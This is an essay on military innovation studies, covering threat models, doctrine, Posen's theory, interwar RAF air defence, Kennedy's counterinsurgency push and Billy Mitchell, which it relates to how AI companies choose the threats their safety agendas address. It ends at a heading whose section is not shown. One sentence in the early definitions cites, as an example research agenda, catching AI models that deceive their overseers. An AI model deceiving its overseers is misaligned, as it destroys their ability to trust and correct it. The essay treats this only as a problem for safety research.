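# Why organizations choose the threats they prepare for, and what this means for AI safety agendas

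## Threat models, military doctrine and what a wrong choice is

Military innovation studies, a field of political science and history that dates from the 1980s, is the study of how armed forces change the way they prepare for and fight wars. An armed force has to decide in peacetime which war to prepare for, usually long before anyone can know whether it chose correctly. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision, since many of the harms they fear most have not happened yet. The military research may therefore help explain how AI companies and AI safety researchers choose which dangers to work on, though it may not apply well to them.

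A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and how severe the harm could be. Organizations use threat models to decide what to prepare for. For most of the Cold War, the Western allies' threat model in Europe was an attack from the east by Soviet-led armies, in numbers the allies could not match. An AI company's threat model might be that someone with no laboratory training could get enough help from a chatbot to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. The detail matters because a claim as vague as "AI could be dangerous" can't be tested.

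Doctrine is an armed force's official view of how it will fight, which reflects the kind of war it expects. *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017) calls it a "tangible representation of a military's institutional belief system". The German army's doctrine before the Second World War emphasized speed and destroying the enemy's forces in battle. The closest thing AI companies have to doctrine is a safety framework, a published policy that names the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. If a framework includes a test for help with biological weapons but none for, say, theft of the model, it implies a view of where harm will come from, even if nobody at the company would put it that way.

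A safety agenda is the set of problems that a company or research community works on to reduce the dangers of AI. For example, a research group might work for years on catching models that deceive their overseers. The military counterpart is the set of problems that a service's planners and laboratories work on. One such problem for the United States was how to get satellite images of Soviet forces in near-real time.

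An organization can have an agenda before it has a threat model. It may inherit a set of problems, along with people who are good at working on them, and decide afterwards which danger this work is supposed to address.

### Why preparation comes before the evidence

A new warship or combat aircraft can take a decade or more to design and build, and an officer needs something like twenty years of service before commanding a large formation. Armed forces that wait for a war to show them what they need will have to fight it with what they already have. But war is also the only full test of their preparations. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) calls combat the field's "ultimate audit". Most armed forces fight a major opponent only once in a generation, if at all.

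Smaller wars and exercises supply evidence, but it may be about a different kind of war. The United States spent nearly two decades fighting insurgents and terrorists. Haelig, in Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, warns that methods that worked there could leave planners overconfident about a war with a near-equal power, and advises against building for one specific future. Tuck (2023), a strategic studies scholar at King's College London, argues that most wars are a race between the two sides to correct the mistaken assumptions they started with, so how quickly an army adjusts matters more than how detailed its forecast is. This is probably right, but flexibility has limits, because a navy that expects to adapt still has to choose which ships to order.

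AI developers can run tests far more often than armies can fight wars, but those tests mostly measure the AI model. They can show that it answers questions about pathogens accurately, but not whether a real attacker would use a chatbot at all, or would fail at a later step that no chatbot can help with. Only an attempted attack would test those parts of the threat model.

### Four ways to get a threat wrong

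The simplest error is to leave a threat out. The US Army went into Afghanistan and Iraq with little usable doctrine for the long insurgencies that followed, and *Lessons from the Past*, published by the Association of the United States Army, says that operating without applicable doctrine can have strategic consequences. An organization's own members find it hard to notice an omitted threat because none of them has the job of watching for it.

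An organization can also identify the right threat but expect it to come by the wrong route. In May 1940 the French high command was sure that Germany would attack. It expected the main blow in central Belgium and sent its best mobile divisions there, but the main German armored force came through the Ardennes forest to the south. Such preparation is not all wasted, since divisions can move, but it can also do harm by putting the defenders in the wrong place. An AI company would make the same mistake if it guarded its public chatbot against misuse while an attacker stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

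An organization can also list the right threats but give them the wrong weight. Suppose a company lists both biological misuse and theft of its models, and assigns forty people to the first and two to the second. Its published list of threats would look complete, and the error, if it is one, would show only in the staffing and the budget. This is also the easiest of the errors to repair, because the two people already know what anyone moved from the larger team would need to learn.

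The last way a choice can be wrong is in its timing. In 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to plan on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years, and it kept renewing that assumption until 1932. The forecast was correct for the first decade, but renewing it did harm because the arms industry shrank in the meantime and rearmament had to start from what was left. Preparing too early also has drawbacks, because equipment ages and people stop listening to a warning they have heard for years without result.

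Some real cases are hard to classify. Tuck quotes Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, saying in 2021 that "nobody uses tanks anymore" and that the next wars would be about cyber attacks, hybrid warfare and space. A few months later Russian tanks crossed into Ukraine. Whether Johnson had the route wrong or was too early in predicting the tank's decline depends on what happens to tanks over the next twenty years.

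### Bad decisions and bad luck

All four errors are errors of outcome. They do not show that the people who made the choice were unreasonable, although it is easy to infer that from a bad outcome.

The better choice can still look wrong afterwards. Suppose an army faces two independent threats over its planning period. The first has a one in ten chance of arriving and would destroy 1,000 units of whatever the army is trying to protect. The second has a six in ten chance and would destroy 50. The army can prepare for only one, and preparing halves the loss. Preparing for the first saves 50 units on average (a tenth of 500), while preparing for the second saves 15 (six tenths of 25), so the first is the better choice. But there is a 54% chance that the second threat will arrive and the first will not, and the army will then look as if it prepared for the wrong threat.

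The US Army in Vietnam may be an example of this. An anonymous senior officer in Saigon supposedly refused to see the army's institutions and doctrine "destroyed just to win this lousy war". Historians usually cite the remark as proof of a closed mind. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, asks whether it was really so stupid, given that the army's main task was to prepare for conventional war in Europe. Losing in Vietnam was terrible for those involved, but losing in Europe would have been much worse for the United States, and rebuilding the army around jungle patrols might have made that defeat more likely.

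The weakness of this defense is that any organization can use it. An army that preferred tank warfare and never looked hard at the alternatives would give the same explanation afterwards. Tuck suspects that armed forces tend to choose the futures that suit their existing preferences. So a fair judgment has to rest on how the organization decided, including whether its planners looked at the evidence they had, estimated the harm each mistake would cause, and would have accepted a conclusion that hurt their own branch. Historians can find evidence of this in memoranda and budgets without relying on the outcome, though it takes longer than checking who won.

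When a threat never arrives, it is hard to judge the decision to prepare for it, even from the outcome. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration adopted the New Look, a policy of deterring the Soviet Union with long-range bombers and nuclear weapons instead of large conventional forces. In *Transformation in Context* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the American armor officer Christopher Jordan uses the policy as an example of doctrine giving a purpose to a technology that was already seven years old. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, perhaps because the bombers deterred it, or perhaps because its leaders never meant to attack.

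The long peace is weak evidence about whether deterrence worked or Soviet leaders had no intention of attacking. The chance of no attack might have been 95 percent if deterrence was at work and 99 percent if they had no such intention. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result. Seeing no attack multiplies the odds in favor of deterrence by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. Better evidence has to come from other sources, such as the other side's archives or its behavior in places the threat did not cover. A company that blocks dangerous requests to its model has slightly better evidence, because an attacker who tries and gives up may leave a record, though one who is deterred from trying leaves none.

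Deterrence also works against some threats and not others. The New Look's designers hoped to answer future wars like Korea with atomic strikes. The threat of such strikes did not prevent the next large American land war, in Vietnam, or help the United States fight it.

### Military innovation studies and its evidence

Adam Grissom's 2006 survey, "The Future of Military Innovation Studies", sorted the research into four schools by what each takes to be the main source of change. Most scholars in the field still use this classification.

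- The first looks at civil-military relations. It starts from Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), and holds that civilian leaders push armed forces to change, with help from unconventional officers inside.
- Another puts rivalry between services at the center. Armies, navies and air forces compete for missions and money, and a new kind of war is a chance to gain both.
- A third school, which owes most to Stephen Rosen's work, looks at rivalry within a service, where branches such as infantry and armor argue over what the next war will be like.
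- The cultural school, to which Elizabeth Kier's study of interwar France and Britain belongs, holds that members' shared beliefs about their work shape which changes they can imagine or accept.

Grissom's list leaves out two obvious explanations, that armed forces prepare for whatever threatens them most or for whatever new technology makes possible. Grissom considered both but excluded them because the field had come to see them as background conditions at best. Foreign danger may make change possible without settling which change an armed force makes. That is a strong claim, and if it is right, it casts doubt on the assumption that an organization's threat model simply reflects the threats.

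The four schools rest on less evidence than one might expect from the number of books about them. Major wars are rare, and Stott and colleagues note that American examples dominate the literature. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the years between the world wars. Posen tested his theory on interwar France, Britain and Germany, and Kier studied two of the three again. Small Wars Journal's 2025 article still draws on German and British tanks and the Royal Air Force. Historians disagree about what happened in those years, so a theory that relies on one account of the period repeats any errors in it. Griffin points to Robert Doughty's respected account of French doctrine, which differs in important respects from both Posen's and Kier's.

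Everyone who studies these cases also knows how they ended. The historian Michael Neiberg has observed that much military history is written to explain why the winners won. Readers who know that France fell will find it hard to see a French staff paper from 1935 as a reasonable bet.

The definition of innovation makes this worse. Grissom found that scholars tacitly count a change as an innovation only if it makes an armed force significantly more effective, judged by battlefield results. Kuo's *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021) quotes his remark that "few would consider studying counterproductive policies as innovations". Grissom admitted that defining a change by its consequences was methodologically awkward, and that many modern armed forces exist mainly to deter, which battlefield results do not measure. The World's *unmaking modern strategy part i* (2022)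 reports that Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck have since proposed a definition based on intent, which counts a change designed to increase military power even if it fails.

Defining innovation as change that worked limits what the research can show. If a study of only successful changes finds that armed forces change when reformers win control of promotions, it cannot show whether that control helps an armed force choose well or merely helps it commit to something. The same mechanism might spread a bad idea just as effectively. Rosen looked for mistaken innovations in the American armed forces and reported finding no clear-cut case. Kuo disputes the general picture in the dissertation *Military Magic*, where two of the three comparisons are American. The conference abstract *All the Ships that Never Sank* says that "severe selection bias" undermines the literature. Griffin notes that scholars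 also rarely study an armed force that refused to change and was right.

Griffin's broader criticism is that the schools rarely compete, because their supporters are "remarkably conflict-averse". Each school tends to present its explanation as an addition to the others, and even scholars of culture mostly don't treat culture as a cause in its own right. Griffin attributes this partly to the field's closeness to the military. Almost all of the research comes from serving or former officers, defense think tanks and academics with military ties, who want findings that armed forces can use. He grants that avoiding conflict has kept the field open to new ideas. But it also means that several explanations of the same case can coexist for decades without anyone finding out which one is correct.

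Small Wars Journal's article attributes the Royal Air Force's turn from bombers toward fighters and radar before 1940 to the service's willingness to adapt, while Posen attributes it to pressure from civilian leaders. Both accounts fit the result, but they disagree about what the air force would have done without that pressure.

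## Civilian intervention

Posen believes that the Royal Air Force (RAF), left to itself, would have kept preparing to bomb Germany and neglected the fighters that defended Britain in 1940. He derives this from a general theory of armed forces. Historians have disputed the British example in great detail, and some parts of the theory have withstood that dispute better than others.

### Posen's theory, premise by premise

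The theory assumes that officers, like the staff of any large organization, want to run their own affairs, have more money and people, and face few surprises. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes that follows much the same reasoning, offers a reason that officers want these things more strongly than most professionals do. A doctor who dislikes one employer can find another, sometimes abroad, but an officer has only one possible employer, so the size, wealth and independence of the service matter a great deal to anyone who has made a career in it.

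Officers also face more uncertainty, because only war fully tests their methods, and in war an opponent is trying to make those methods fail. A settled doctrine helps because units that lose contact with headquarters can still guess what their neighbors will do. Posen concludes that armed forces will resist major change in peacetime. According to the lecture notes, just before a war "an agreed poor doctrine may be preferable to none at all".

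Posen expects the same motives to lead officers to favor offensive doctrines, even when their government has no wish to conquer anyone. An attacker carries out a rehearsed plan and forces the defender to improvise. Offensive campaigns also need larger forces, and therefore larger budgets, and are harder for civilians to supervise.

In quiet times politicians let this happen. Doctrine is technical, and officers are good at keeping outsiders away from it, often by appealing to secrecy. In the lecture notes' example, Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, tried hard to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. In a later essay that the Niskanen Center summarizes, Posen lists possible civilian intervention among the uncertainties that doctrine helps armed forces manage. If he is right, doctrine appeals to officers partly because it keeps ministers out.

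Politicians become more willing to intervene when a foreign threat grows. Posen bases this claim on balance of power theory, which holds that states respond to a stronger rival by arming or finding allies. Politicians who fear losing a war will risk a quarrel with their generals and begin to ask whether the doctrine suits the war they expect. But they lack the expertise to design a better one, so they need a maverick, an officer with unconventional ideas who is willing to work with civilians to reshape the military.

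In Posen's account of the interwar years, Hitler backed Heinz Guderian and other German officers who wanted fast armored divisions. In Britain, ministers made the air force build fighters even though it was devoted to bombing. In France, politicians mostly left the army alone, and its slow, tightly controlled way of fighting became more rigid, although other scholars blame the army's culture. Across the three cases, Posen found that fear of foreign enemies (balance of power theory) explained more about doctrine than officers' institutional interests did (organization theory).

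### The RAF before 1934

Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of its first decade, thought that the way to stop an enemy from bombing London was to bomb the enemy harder. His successors mostly agreed. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* summarizes Posen's account, in which ministers imposed a defensive strategy on this reluctant service. They started developing radar in 1934, before which "almost nothing of any use had been done", and gave fighters priority over bombers in 1937. Dowding, a maverick who commanded the fighters from 1936, helped the ministers.

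Several writers reply that the RAF had been working on air defense all along. Rosen, who doubts that civilian leaders generally have much influence on military innovation, argues that the RAF's leaders supported air defense from 1923. The historian John Ferris considers British air defense the best in the world by 1934. *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, by Alexander, who was an RAF group captain, and David Jordan, who teaches at Britain's staff college, builds on Ferris's research. Both also published in the RAF's own journal, so they had some reason to think well of the service, but much of their case rests on decisions and numbers that a skeptic can check.

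On June 13, 1917, German bombers attacked London in daylight, killing 162 people and injuring 432. The War Cabinet appointed a committee made up of Prime Minister David Lloyd George and the South African general Jan Smuts. Eight days later they recommended putting London's fighters and ground defenses under one commander. Major General E. B. Ashmore got the job. He placed a belt of guns east of the city with a fighter zone behind it, and improved the telephone lines from his observers. According to Jordan, Ashmore's headquarters could receive a report within a minute of its origin and have fighters in the air within another five.

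The British official history of home defense is less favorable about the wartime results. Its first chapter, *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, estimates that the defenders succeeded against about one in twenty of the aircraft that came within reach, and dates the full system of centralized control to after the last German raid. The government then dismantled nearly all of it. By the end of 1920, London had no guns or searchlights, and no fighter squadron was specifically assigned to home defense. The claim of continuous development therefore holds only from 1922. Until then, only the stored equipment and the knowledge of the people who had used it survived.

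The revival in 1922 came from a comparison with France. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister chairing a defense committee, learned that France's striking force had about 300 bombers and 300 fighters, against fewer than 40 British aircraft. Nobody in government thought a French attack at all likely, but France was the strongest air power within range, and planners needed something to measure their preparations against. In August the Cabinet approved a home defense force of 23 squadrons, 14 of bombers and 9 of fighters.

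Air Commodore J. M. Steel and Colonel W. H. Bartholomew then worked out how to use the fighters. They drew a zone 15 miles deep around London, from Cambridgeshire to Wiltshire. They set it well back from the coast because fighters needed time to climb after observers reported a raid. The plan required 264 guns and 672 searchlights. The official history calls the plan a direct though remote ancestor of the system Britain used in 1940.

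A new government raised the total to 52 squadrons in June 1923, and in July Trenchard met his senior officers to decide how to divide the squadrons. Alexander found the minutes, which record what each man proposed.

| Proposal | Bomber squadrons | Fighter squadrons |
|---|---|---|
| Trenchard's opening position | 39 | 13 |
| Brooke-Popham, RAF Staff College | 38 | 14 |
| Vyvyan, Coastal Area | 36 | 16 |
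| Higgins, Inland Area | 33 | 19 |
| Steel, Deputy Chief of the Air Staff | 32 | 20 |
| Trenchard's decision | 35 | 17 |

All four subordinates wanted more fighters than Trenchard did, and his final figure was almost exactly the average of theirs. Higgins and Steel, who asked for the most, had both worked on air defense. Higgins had been Ashmore's deputy in the war, and Steel had just helped write the 1922 plan. Jordan describes senior officers who could outvote their chief, but judging by the minutes, it seems more likely that Trenchard let himself be persuaded. Either way, officers who all shared one view of air warfare would not have given such different figures.

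Most of the planned force still consisted of bombers meant for attacking foreign cities. Fighters made up 39 percent of the force planned in 1922 and only 33 percent of the force planned in 1923. Alexander points out that reservists were to fill part of 13 bomber squadrons while regulars manned the fighters, and that the first 18 squadrons to form were evenly split between bombers and fighters, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

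### What the exercises showed

From the mid-1920s the RAF practiced intercepting its own bombers. In 1927 the defenders intercepted half the raids, doing best in clear weather and worst when the bombers could hide in cloud. In 1928 they intercepted 48 of 57 daylight raids, or 84 percent. In 1931 fighters that waited on the ground until controllers sent them up met 83 percent of daylight raids on London and 46 percent of night raids.

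These results are good evidence that the RAF took air defense seriously and was improving at it, but weaker evidence about what would have happened in a war, partly because fighters could intercept a raid without stopping it. Suppose that fighters met 83 percent of the bombers and shot down one in ten of those. Then about 92 percent of the bombers would get past them. But if the enemy kept losing bombers at that rate and didn't replace them, only 42 percent of its force would be left after ten raids. The exercises were therefore encouraging to people who expected a long campaign, but offered little comfort to a minister who feared that a single day's bombing would bring London to collapse.

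This helps resolve a disagreement over whether Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister, was being honest when he told the public in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Alexander calls him disingenuous, given the exercise results. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the second chapter of the official history, defends him. Bombers had doubled in speed since 1918, so fighters would soon have to take off while the enemy was still out at sea, and nobody yet had a reliable way to detect aircraft at that distance. The huge concrete mirrors that the RAF built to catch engine noise did disappointingly in trials. Baldwin's defenders have the stronger case, because the 1931 exercise tested the bombers of that year and he was worried about the next ones. Alexander himself reports that by 1933 the commander of Britain's air defenses wanted the whole scheme reviewed because observers could not give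 enough warning of faster day bombers.

Historians have also asked whether the umpires favored one side. A widely cited account from the time implies that they counted bombers as twice as effective as fighters. Alexander thinks this misreads the RAF's use of a formula by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which the fighting power of a force rises with the square of its numbers. If the umpires did favor bombers, the real defenses were probably better than their scores indicated.

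A bigger problem is that the RAF played both sides in these exercises. The attackers flew as British officers thought bombers should, without fighter escorts, which the RAF had discounted. The defenders learned to attack in tight three-aircraft formations, known as vics, that worked against unescorted bombers. But in 1940 the Germans had airfields in France and sent fighters with their bombers. The RAF had adopted both the vic and the Defiant, a fighter with a gun turret meant for shooting down unescorted bombers, after carefully studying the evidence it had. Jordan notes that only combat revealed the vic as a mistake, and that the German escorts also made the Defiant ineffective.

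Even so, peacetime exercises tested fighter defense better than bombing. An exercise could measure whether a controller on the ground could bring fighters to a raid, but not whether bombing would break the will of a foreign population, the central claim of Trenchard's doctrine. The view in the lecture notes that peacetime practice proves very little is fair for bombing's effect on morale but too strong for fighter interception.

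### Who pushed whom

Alexander's account of 1934 provides the clearest evidence for Posen. With Germany rearming, officials at the Foreign Office and the Treasury wanted 25 more squadrons for home defense. Sir Edward Ellington, then head of the RAF, resisted in defense of the offensive. He wrote that he would accept no increase in fighters at the expense of bombers until the old 52-squadron force was complete, and that he saw no need for more than 17 fighter squadrons. The Cabinet overruled him at the urging of Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, who was worried about Germany and public opinion. Chamberlain almost doubled the money proposed for the RAF and cut the navy's by 60 percent and the army's by half. The resulting plan included 28 fighter squadrons.

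A year later the two sides reversed positions. An RAF-led committee had redrawn the defenses to face Germany, with a continuous zone running from the south coast around London to the River Tees. The Air Staff wanted the scheme completed by 1942, but ministers approved only part of the first stage, with 136 guns and 1,008 searchlights by 1940, partly because of the cost. They also adopted an air expansion plan for 70 bomber squadrons and 35 fighter squadrons, the two-to-one ratio that the Air Staff had long favored. Ministers wanted an air force that would frighten Germany and calm voters, and searchlights did little for either purpose. The dispute was therefore not simply between politicians who wanted defense and airmen who wanted attack.

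Posen gives the most weight to an intervention in late 1937. Chamberlain, by then prime minister, had concluded that Britain could not afford to match the German air force. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defense, recommended building fighters first, to protect the economy from a sudden German attack, and heavy bombers later. The decision affected how many fighters Britain would have, but it changed the priority of a program that already existed. The RAF had already written the requirements for the Hurricane and the Spitfire, its control rooms had years of practice, and construction of the first radar stations had begun. The historian Malcolm Smith considers Inskip's review the most important defense document of the decade but also a gamble, since neither the readiness of the fighter force nor estimates of German strength justified it at the time.

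Radar is an awkward example of civilian intervention, because the civilians were scientists cooperating with air force specialists, and no minister had to force the invention on a hostile service. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* gives much of the credit to the chemist Henry Tizard, whose committee took up the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt's proposal in January 1935. The Air Ministry's own director of scientific research had suggested the committee, and Tizard had visited the air defense commander in October 1934 to discuss electrical methods of detection.

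Dowding, too, was more an insider than a maverick. He was the RAF's senior officer for research when Watson-Watt's proposal reached him, and he asked for proof that an aircraft would reflect radio waves. On February 26, 1935, a bomber flew near the Daventry radio station while an improvised receiver picked up its echoes at up to eight miles. Dowding then secured more money for the work than its supporters had first requested. He was certainly important, perhaps decisive, but he acted from a senior post to which the service had appointed him. When he did clash with politicians, he was protecting the air defense system from their demands. In May and June 1940, Winston Churchill repeatedly pressed him to send more fighter squadrons to France, and Dowding resisted because too few would remain to defend Britain.

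The reply to Posen therefore weakens his claim about mavericks more than his claim about civilians. The War Cabinet ordered the defenses of 1917, and the Cabinet ordered the forces of 1922 and 1923. Without those decisions, the RAF would have had few fighters to organize and might not have existed. A substantial group of air officers, several of them at the top of the service, produced the design.

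Ministers ordered the home defense force of 1922, but the RAF had already asked for a larger role. Its survival as a separate service was in doubt, and the French comparison gave Trenchard an argument for preserving it. In Posen's terms, the RAF welcomed intervention because it brought money and independence. That is consistent with his first premise, but it means a government order is poor evidence that the military resisted.

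The civilians feared what planners called a knock-out blow, a massive bombing attack on London at the start of a war, but the official history found more speculation than evidence behind this fear. Germany had built its air force mainly to support its army and had no plan to begin by bombing London. It had to improvise the campaign of 1940 after conquering France, which gave it bases much closer to Britain. Fighters were still useful against the attack that came, though it was not the one ministers had imagined. The system had already survived one such error, since its designers first built it to defend against France and later turned it toward Germany.

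The same ministers paid for the RAF partly by underfunding the army. Alexander accepts that a stronger British force on the continent would have reduced the risk of a French defeat, and that without that defeat there would have been no Battle of Britain. Chamberlain's intervention looks wise when judged by its effect on Fighter Command, but much less so when its effect on the French campaign is included.

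### Kennedy and counterinsurgency

Britain's civilians had air defense specialists to work with, but President John F. Kennedy tried to move the US Army toward a kind of war that most of its leaders did not want to fight. He took office in 1961 believing that the Soviet Union would advance by supporting guerrilla movements in poor countries. He enlarged the Special Forces and set up a senior committee to make government departments take counterinsurgency seriously. Counterinsurgency means defeating an armed rebellion, usually by protecting and winning over the population as well as by fighting.

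All of Posen's conditions were present. Kennedy saw a foreign threat and pressed his demands in person, and unconventional officers were ready to help. The Army wrote manuals and added training courses, but its chief of staff, General George Decker, reportedly assured the president that any good soldier could handle guerrillas. In Vietnam, the Army's main units kept looking for large enemy formations to destroy with firepower. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, classifies the counterinsurgency doctrine of the 1960s as a change in principle but not in practice.

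One reason was that officers did not expect the new work to bring promotion. Another was that Kennedy's administration also wanted stronger conventional forces in Europe, so that the United States could answer a Soviet attack without immediately using nuclear weapons. An army that preferred tanks and artillery could concentrate on Europe and still believe that it was obeying the president.

Civilians had done better a few years earlier with the intercontinental ballistic missile. The US Air Force's leaders preferred crewed bombers, and missiles received little support until Trevor Gardner, a civilian appointee, began promoting them in 1953. He recruited a panel of eminent scientists and helped secure a high-priority program under a sympathetic general, Bernard Schriever. Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) presents this as a case of civilians overcoming military reluctance.

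The difference may be that outsiders can inspect a missile. Gardner could find out whether the program had money and a capable manager, and eventually whether the missile flew. Kennedy could count manuals and hours of instruction, but from Washington he could not easily tell how a battalion was treating Vietnamese villagers. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought that armed forces accept better weapons fairly readily but have far more trouble seeing what those weapons mean for doctrine and organization, a point the MIT lecture notes repeat with some reservations.

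### Change without orders, and orders without change

If Posen is right that armed forces stagnate when civilians leave them alone, Soviet officers should have changed little during the Cold War except when the Communist Party leadership pushed them. Kimberly Zisk's *Engaging the Enemy* (1993) tests this prediction against their responses to three changes in Western plans. These were NATO's move in the 1960s toward fighting with conventional weapons before using nuclear ones, the American adoption of limited nuclear options in the 1970s, and NATO's plan in the 1980s to strike Soviet reinforcements far behind the front.

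Zisk finds that the basic direction of Soviet planning followed these changes. Officers studied NATO's preparations and revised their own ideas about the next war without needing politicians to prompt them. Politicians influenced the details, as did a growing group of civilian defense specialists toward the end of the Cold War. The officers' initiative is a serious problem for the premise that armed forces left alone do not innovate, but less of one for Posen's emphasis on foreign threats, since a foreign threat still starts the process.

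All three changes, however, concerned a war in Europe against NATO, which Soviet officers already regarded as their main task. The changes show that the officers could revise their view of how a familiar enemy would fight. They don't show whether the officers would have accepted a different enemy or a different kind of war, which is what Kennedy asked of the US Army.

Gallo's comparison of the US Army and Marine Corps points to the same conclusion. The Army changed its doctrine five times between the end of the Second World War and 2001, only once in wartime. Its three doctrines for conventional war redefined how it meant to fight. The two for irregular conflict, the counterinsurgency doctrine of the 1960s and a later one that covered peacekeeping among other tasks, changed far less in practice than the Army claimed. Gallo concludes that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient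 for doctrinal change.

That conclusion is probably correct, but intervention could still make change much more likely, just as smoking causes many cases of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. A study of two American services cannot measure that effect very well. Two oceans and a large nuclear arsenal also protected the United States throughout the period, so its leaders had less reason than British ministers in 1938 to fear that a bad doctrine would lose them the country. In Posen's theory, that fear drives civilians to intervene.

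The Marine Corps also shows how hard it is to tell when civilians have intervened. In the late 1940s Marine officers began planning to land troops by helicopter, because one atomic bomb could destroy a fleet massed off a beach. No president ordered this, but the Corps was fighting proposals in Washington that could have reduced it to a minor force, and it needed to show that landings from the sea still had a future. Politicians may have encouraged the new doctrine by questioning whether the country needed Marines.

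### Why some governments get more obedience

Deborah Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) suggests why the same kind of order might work in Britain and fail in the United States. A British cabinet normally controls Parliament, so an officer who dislikes its policy has no one else to appeal to. Over time, British officers learn to anticipate what ministers want. American officers answer to both the president and Congress, which often disagree, and can look to one for protection from the other. Avant uses this difference to explain why the British army adapted to the Boer War and the communist insurgency in Malaya, while the US Army adapted poorly in Vietnam.

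Avant's account also fits the RAF in 1934, because once the Cabinet had overruled Ellington, he had no separate legislature where he could seek allies. Griffin regards her work as one of the most convincing extensions of Posen's approach. It shifts the focus from whether civilians intervene to when officers have to listen to them.

*Civilian Control of the Military*, a study of civil-military relations in several countries, offers a rival explanation. It argues that changes in the threats a state faces ultimately shape the relationship between its soldiers and its politicians. This explains changes within one country better than Avant's account does, because the American constitution was the same in 1950 and 1995. Avant's account better explains why countries facing a similar threat behave differently. Britain and the United States both saw communist insurgencies in Asia as part of the Cold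 War, but their armies responded differently. However, the British army had spent much of its history policing an empire, so Malaya required less adaptation from it than Vietnam required from the American army. With so few cases, it is very difficult to separate the effect of a parliament from the effect of an army's past.

### What survives of the theory

Posen was right that frightened politicians can change what an armed force prepares for, especially when the change is a matter of money and numbers. In 1934 Britain's most senior airman, Ellington, did not want more fighters, but ministers made him plan for them. The RAF probably would not have reached the same strength by 1940 if he had got his way.

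Civilian intervention depends less on mavericks than Posen thought and more on existing expertise. Ministers could expand British air defense quickly because a large group of officers had spent over a decade working out how to do it. The ministers could not have produced that knowledge by ordering it in 1937. Officers also revise their plans without civilian help when the threat concerns a war they already expect to fight, as Soviet officers did, and as the US Army did when preparing for Europe.

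Civilian intervention is least necessary when officers already accept the threat, and officers who reject it can satisfy an order with just manuals and courses. Intervention seems to work best when a service's leaders are reluctant, but some of its members know how to do what the government wants and outsiders can check the result. British fighters and American missiles both fit that description, though two successes are limited evidence for a general rule.

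Civilians who intervene may also choose the wrong threat. Posen's theory explains why ministers start to care about doctrine, and fear of a foreign enemy is a good reason to care. But British ministers most feared a knock-out blow that Germany was not planning, and they prepared much less for the defeat of France.

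## Maverick officers, promotion and rivalry between services

In Posen's theory, ministers who want a new doctrine need a maverick officer to tell them what to ask for. Stephen Rosen agrees that the change has to be made inside the service, but in *Winning the Next War* (1991) he argues that mavericks are usually the wrong people to make it. A new way of fighting lasts only if officers who practice it get promoted, and mavericks seldom have any say in promotions.

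### Who counts as a maverick

To be a maverick in Posen's sense, a serving officer must have unconventional ideas and be willing to work with civilians. An officer who argues for unconventional ideas only at the staff college doesn't qualify, and neither does a general who enlists ministers to defend the existing doctrine.

A respected senior reformer may have equally new ideas, but has made a career in the service's traditional work and promotes change through its own boards, schools and appointments. Rear Admiral William Moffett had spent three decades in the US Navy and commanded ships before he took charge of its aviation in 1921. An outside critic, such as a journalist or an officer of another service, has no authority in the organization and no career there to lose.

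Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, the most famous maverick of the period, was also an outside critic of the Navy. As deputy head of the US Army's Air Service, he went over his superiors' heads to Congress and the newspapers. He also publicly claimed that aircraft had made the Navy's battleships obsolete, and naval officers saw him as an attacker from a rival service. His campaign affected the Army and the Navy quite differently.

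### What Mitchell's campaign did

Mitchell had expertise in air warfare, having led about 1,500 Allied aircraft in the attack on Saint-Mihiel in September 1918. After the war he wanted an independent air force that would take over the aircraft of both the Army and the Navy. When the Navy tested bombs on the old battleship Indiana in 1920, he accused it of rigging the test to make bombs look weak. Horwood and Price (2021), in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*, disagree, noting that the Navy used charges heavier than any bomb a carrier aircraft could then lift. Mitchell got another test, and in the summer of 1921 airmen sank surrendered German warships in public view.

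Rosen thinks that campaigns like this harden resistance, because officers see an outsider attacking their service and stop listening to the argument. The Army's response partly supports this. *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (Ivy, 1997) compares Mitchell with his chief, Major General Mason Patrick, an engineer with 35 years in the Army. Patrick also wanted the airmen to become independent, but over about five years. He worked with politicians on a bill for an air corps that would answer only to the secretary of war. Mitchell was accusing Army and Navy leaders of negligence, and the opposition he aroused helped weaken the bill. The act that passed in 1926, after a court-martial had convicted Mitchell, kept the airmen inside the Army with limited autonomy.

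Ivy holds Mitchell primarily responsible for America not having an independent air force between the wars, which is probably too harsh. Ivy also says that the act needed the public pressure Mitchell created, and that Patrick encouraged some of his dealings with the press. The Navy and the Army's General Staff would have opposed independence under any leader.

Mitchell may have helped naval aviation more, even though he wanted to take it away from the Navy. Ivy gives him much of the credit for the decision to create the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, because senior naval officers feared that a new air force would absorb their aircraft unless they organized them properly first. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, adds that Mitchell's campaign forced naval aviators to prove their case at sea.

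In 1919, two years before the German ships sank, the Navy had already decided to convert a coal ship into its first carrier. In February 1921 Admiral William Sims, the president of the Naval War College, told a congressional committee that the carrier might become a more powerful ship than the battleship. Horwood and Price also stress that American naval officers were appalled when the new RAF absorbed Britain's naval aviation in 1918. Mitchell's threat probably made them move faster in a direction some of them already favored, but it did not make them accept his theory that aircraft alone would win wars.

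### How peacetime innovation works, according to Rosen

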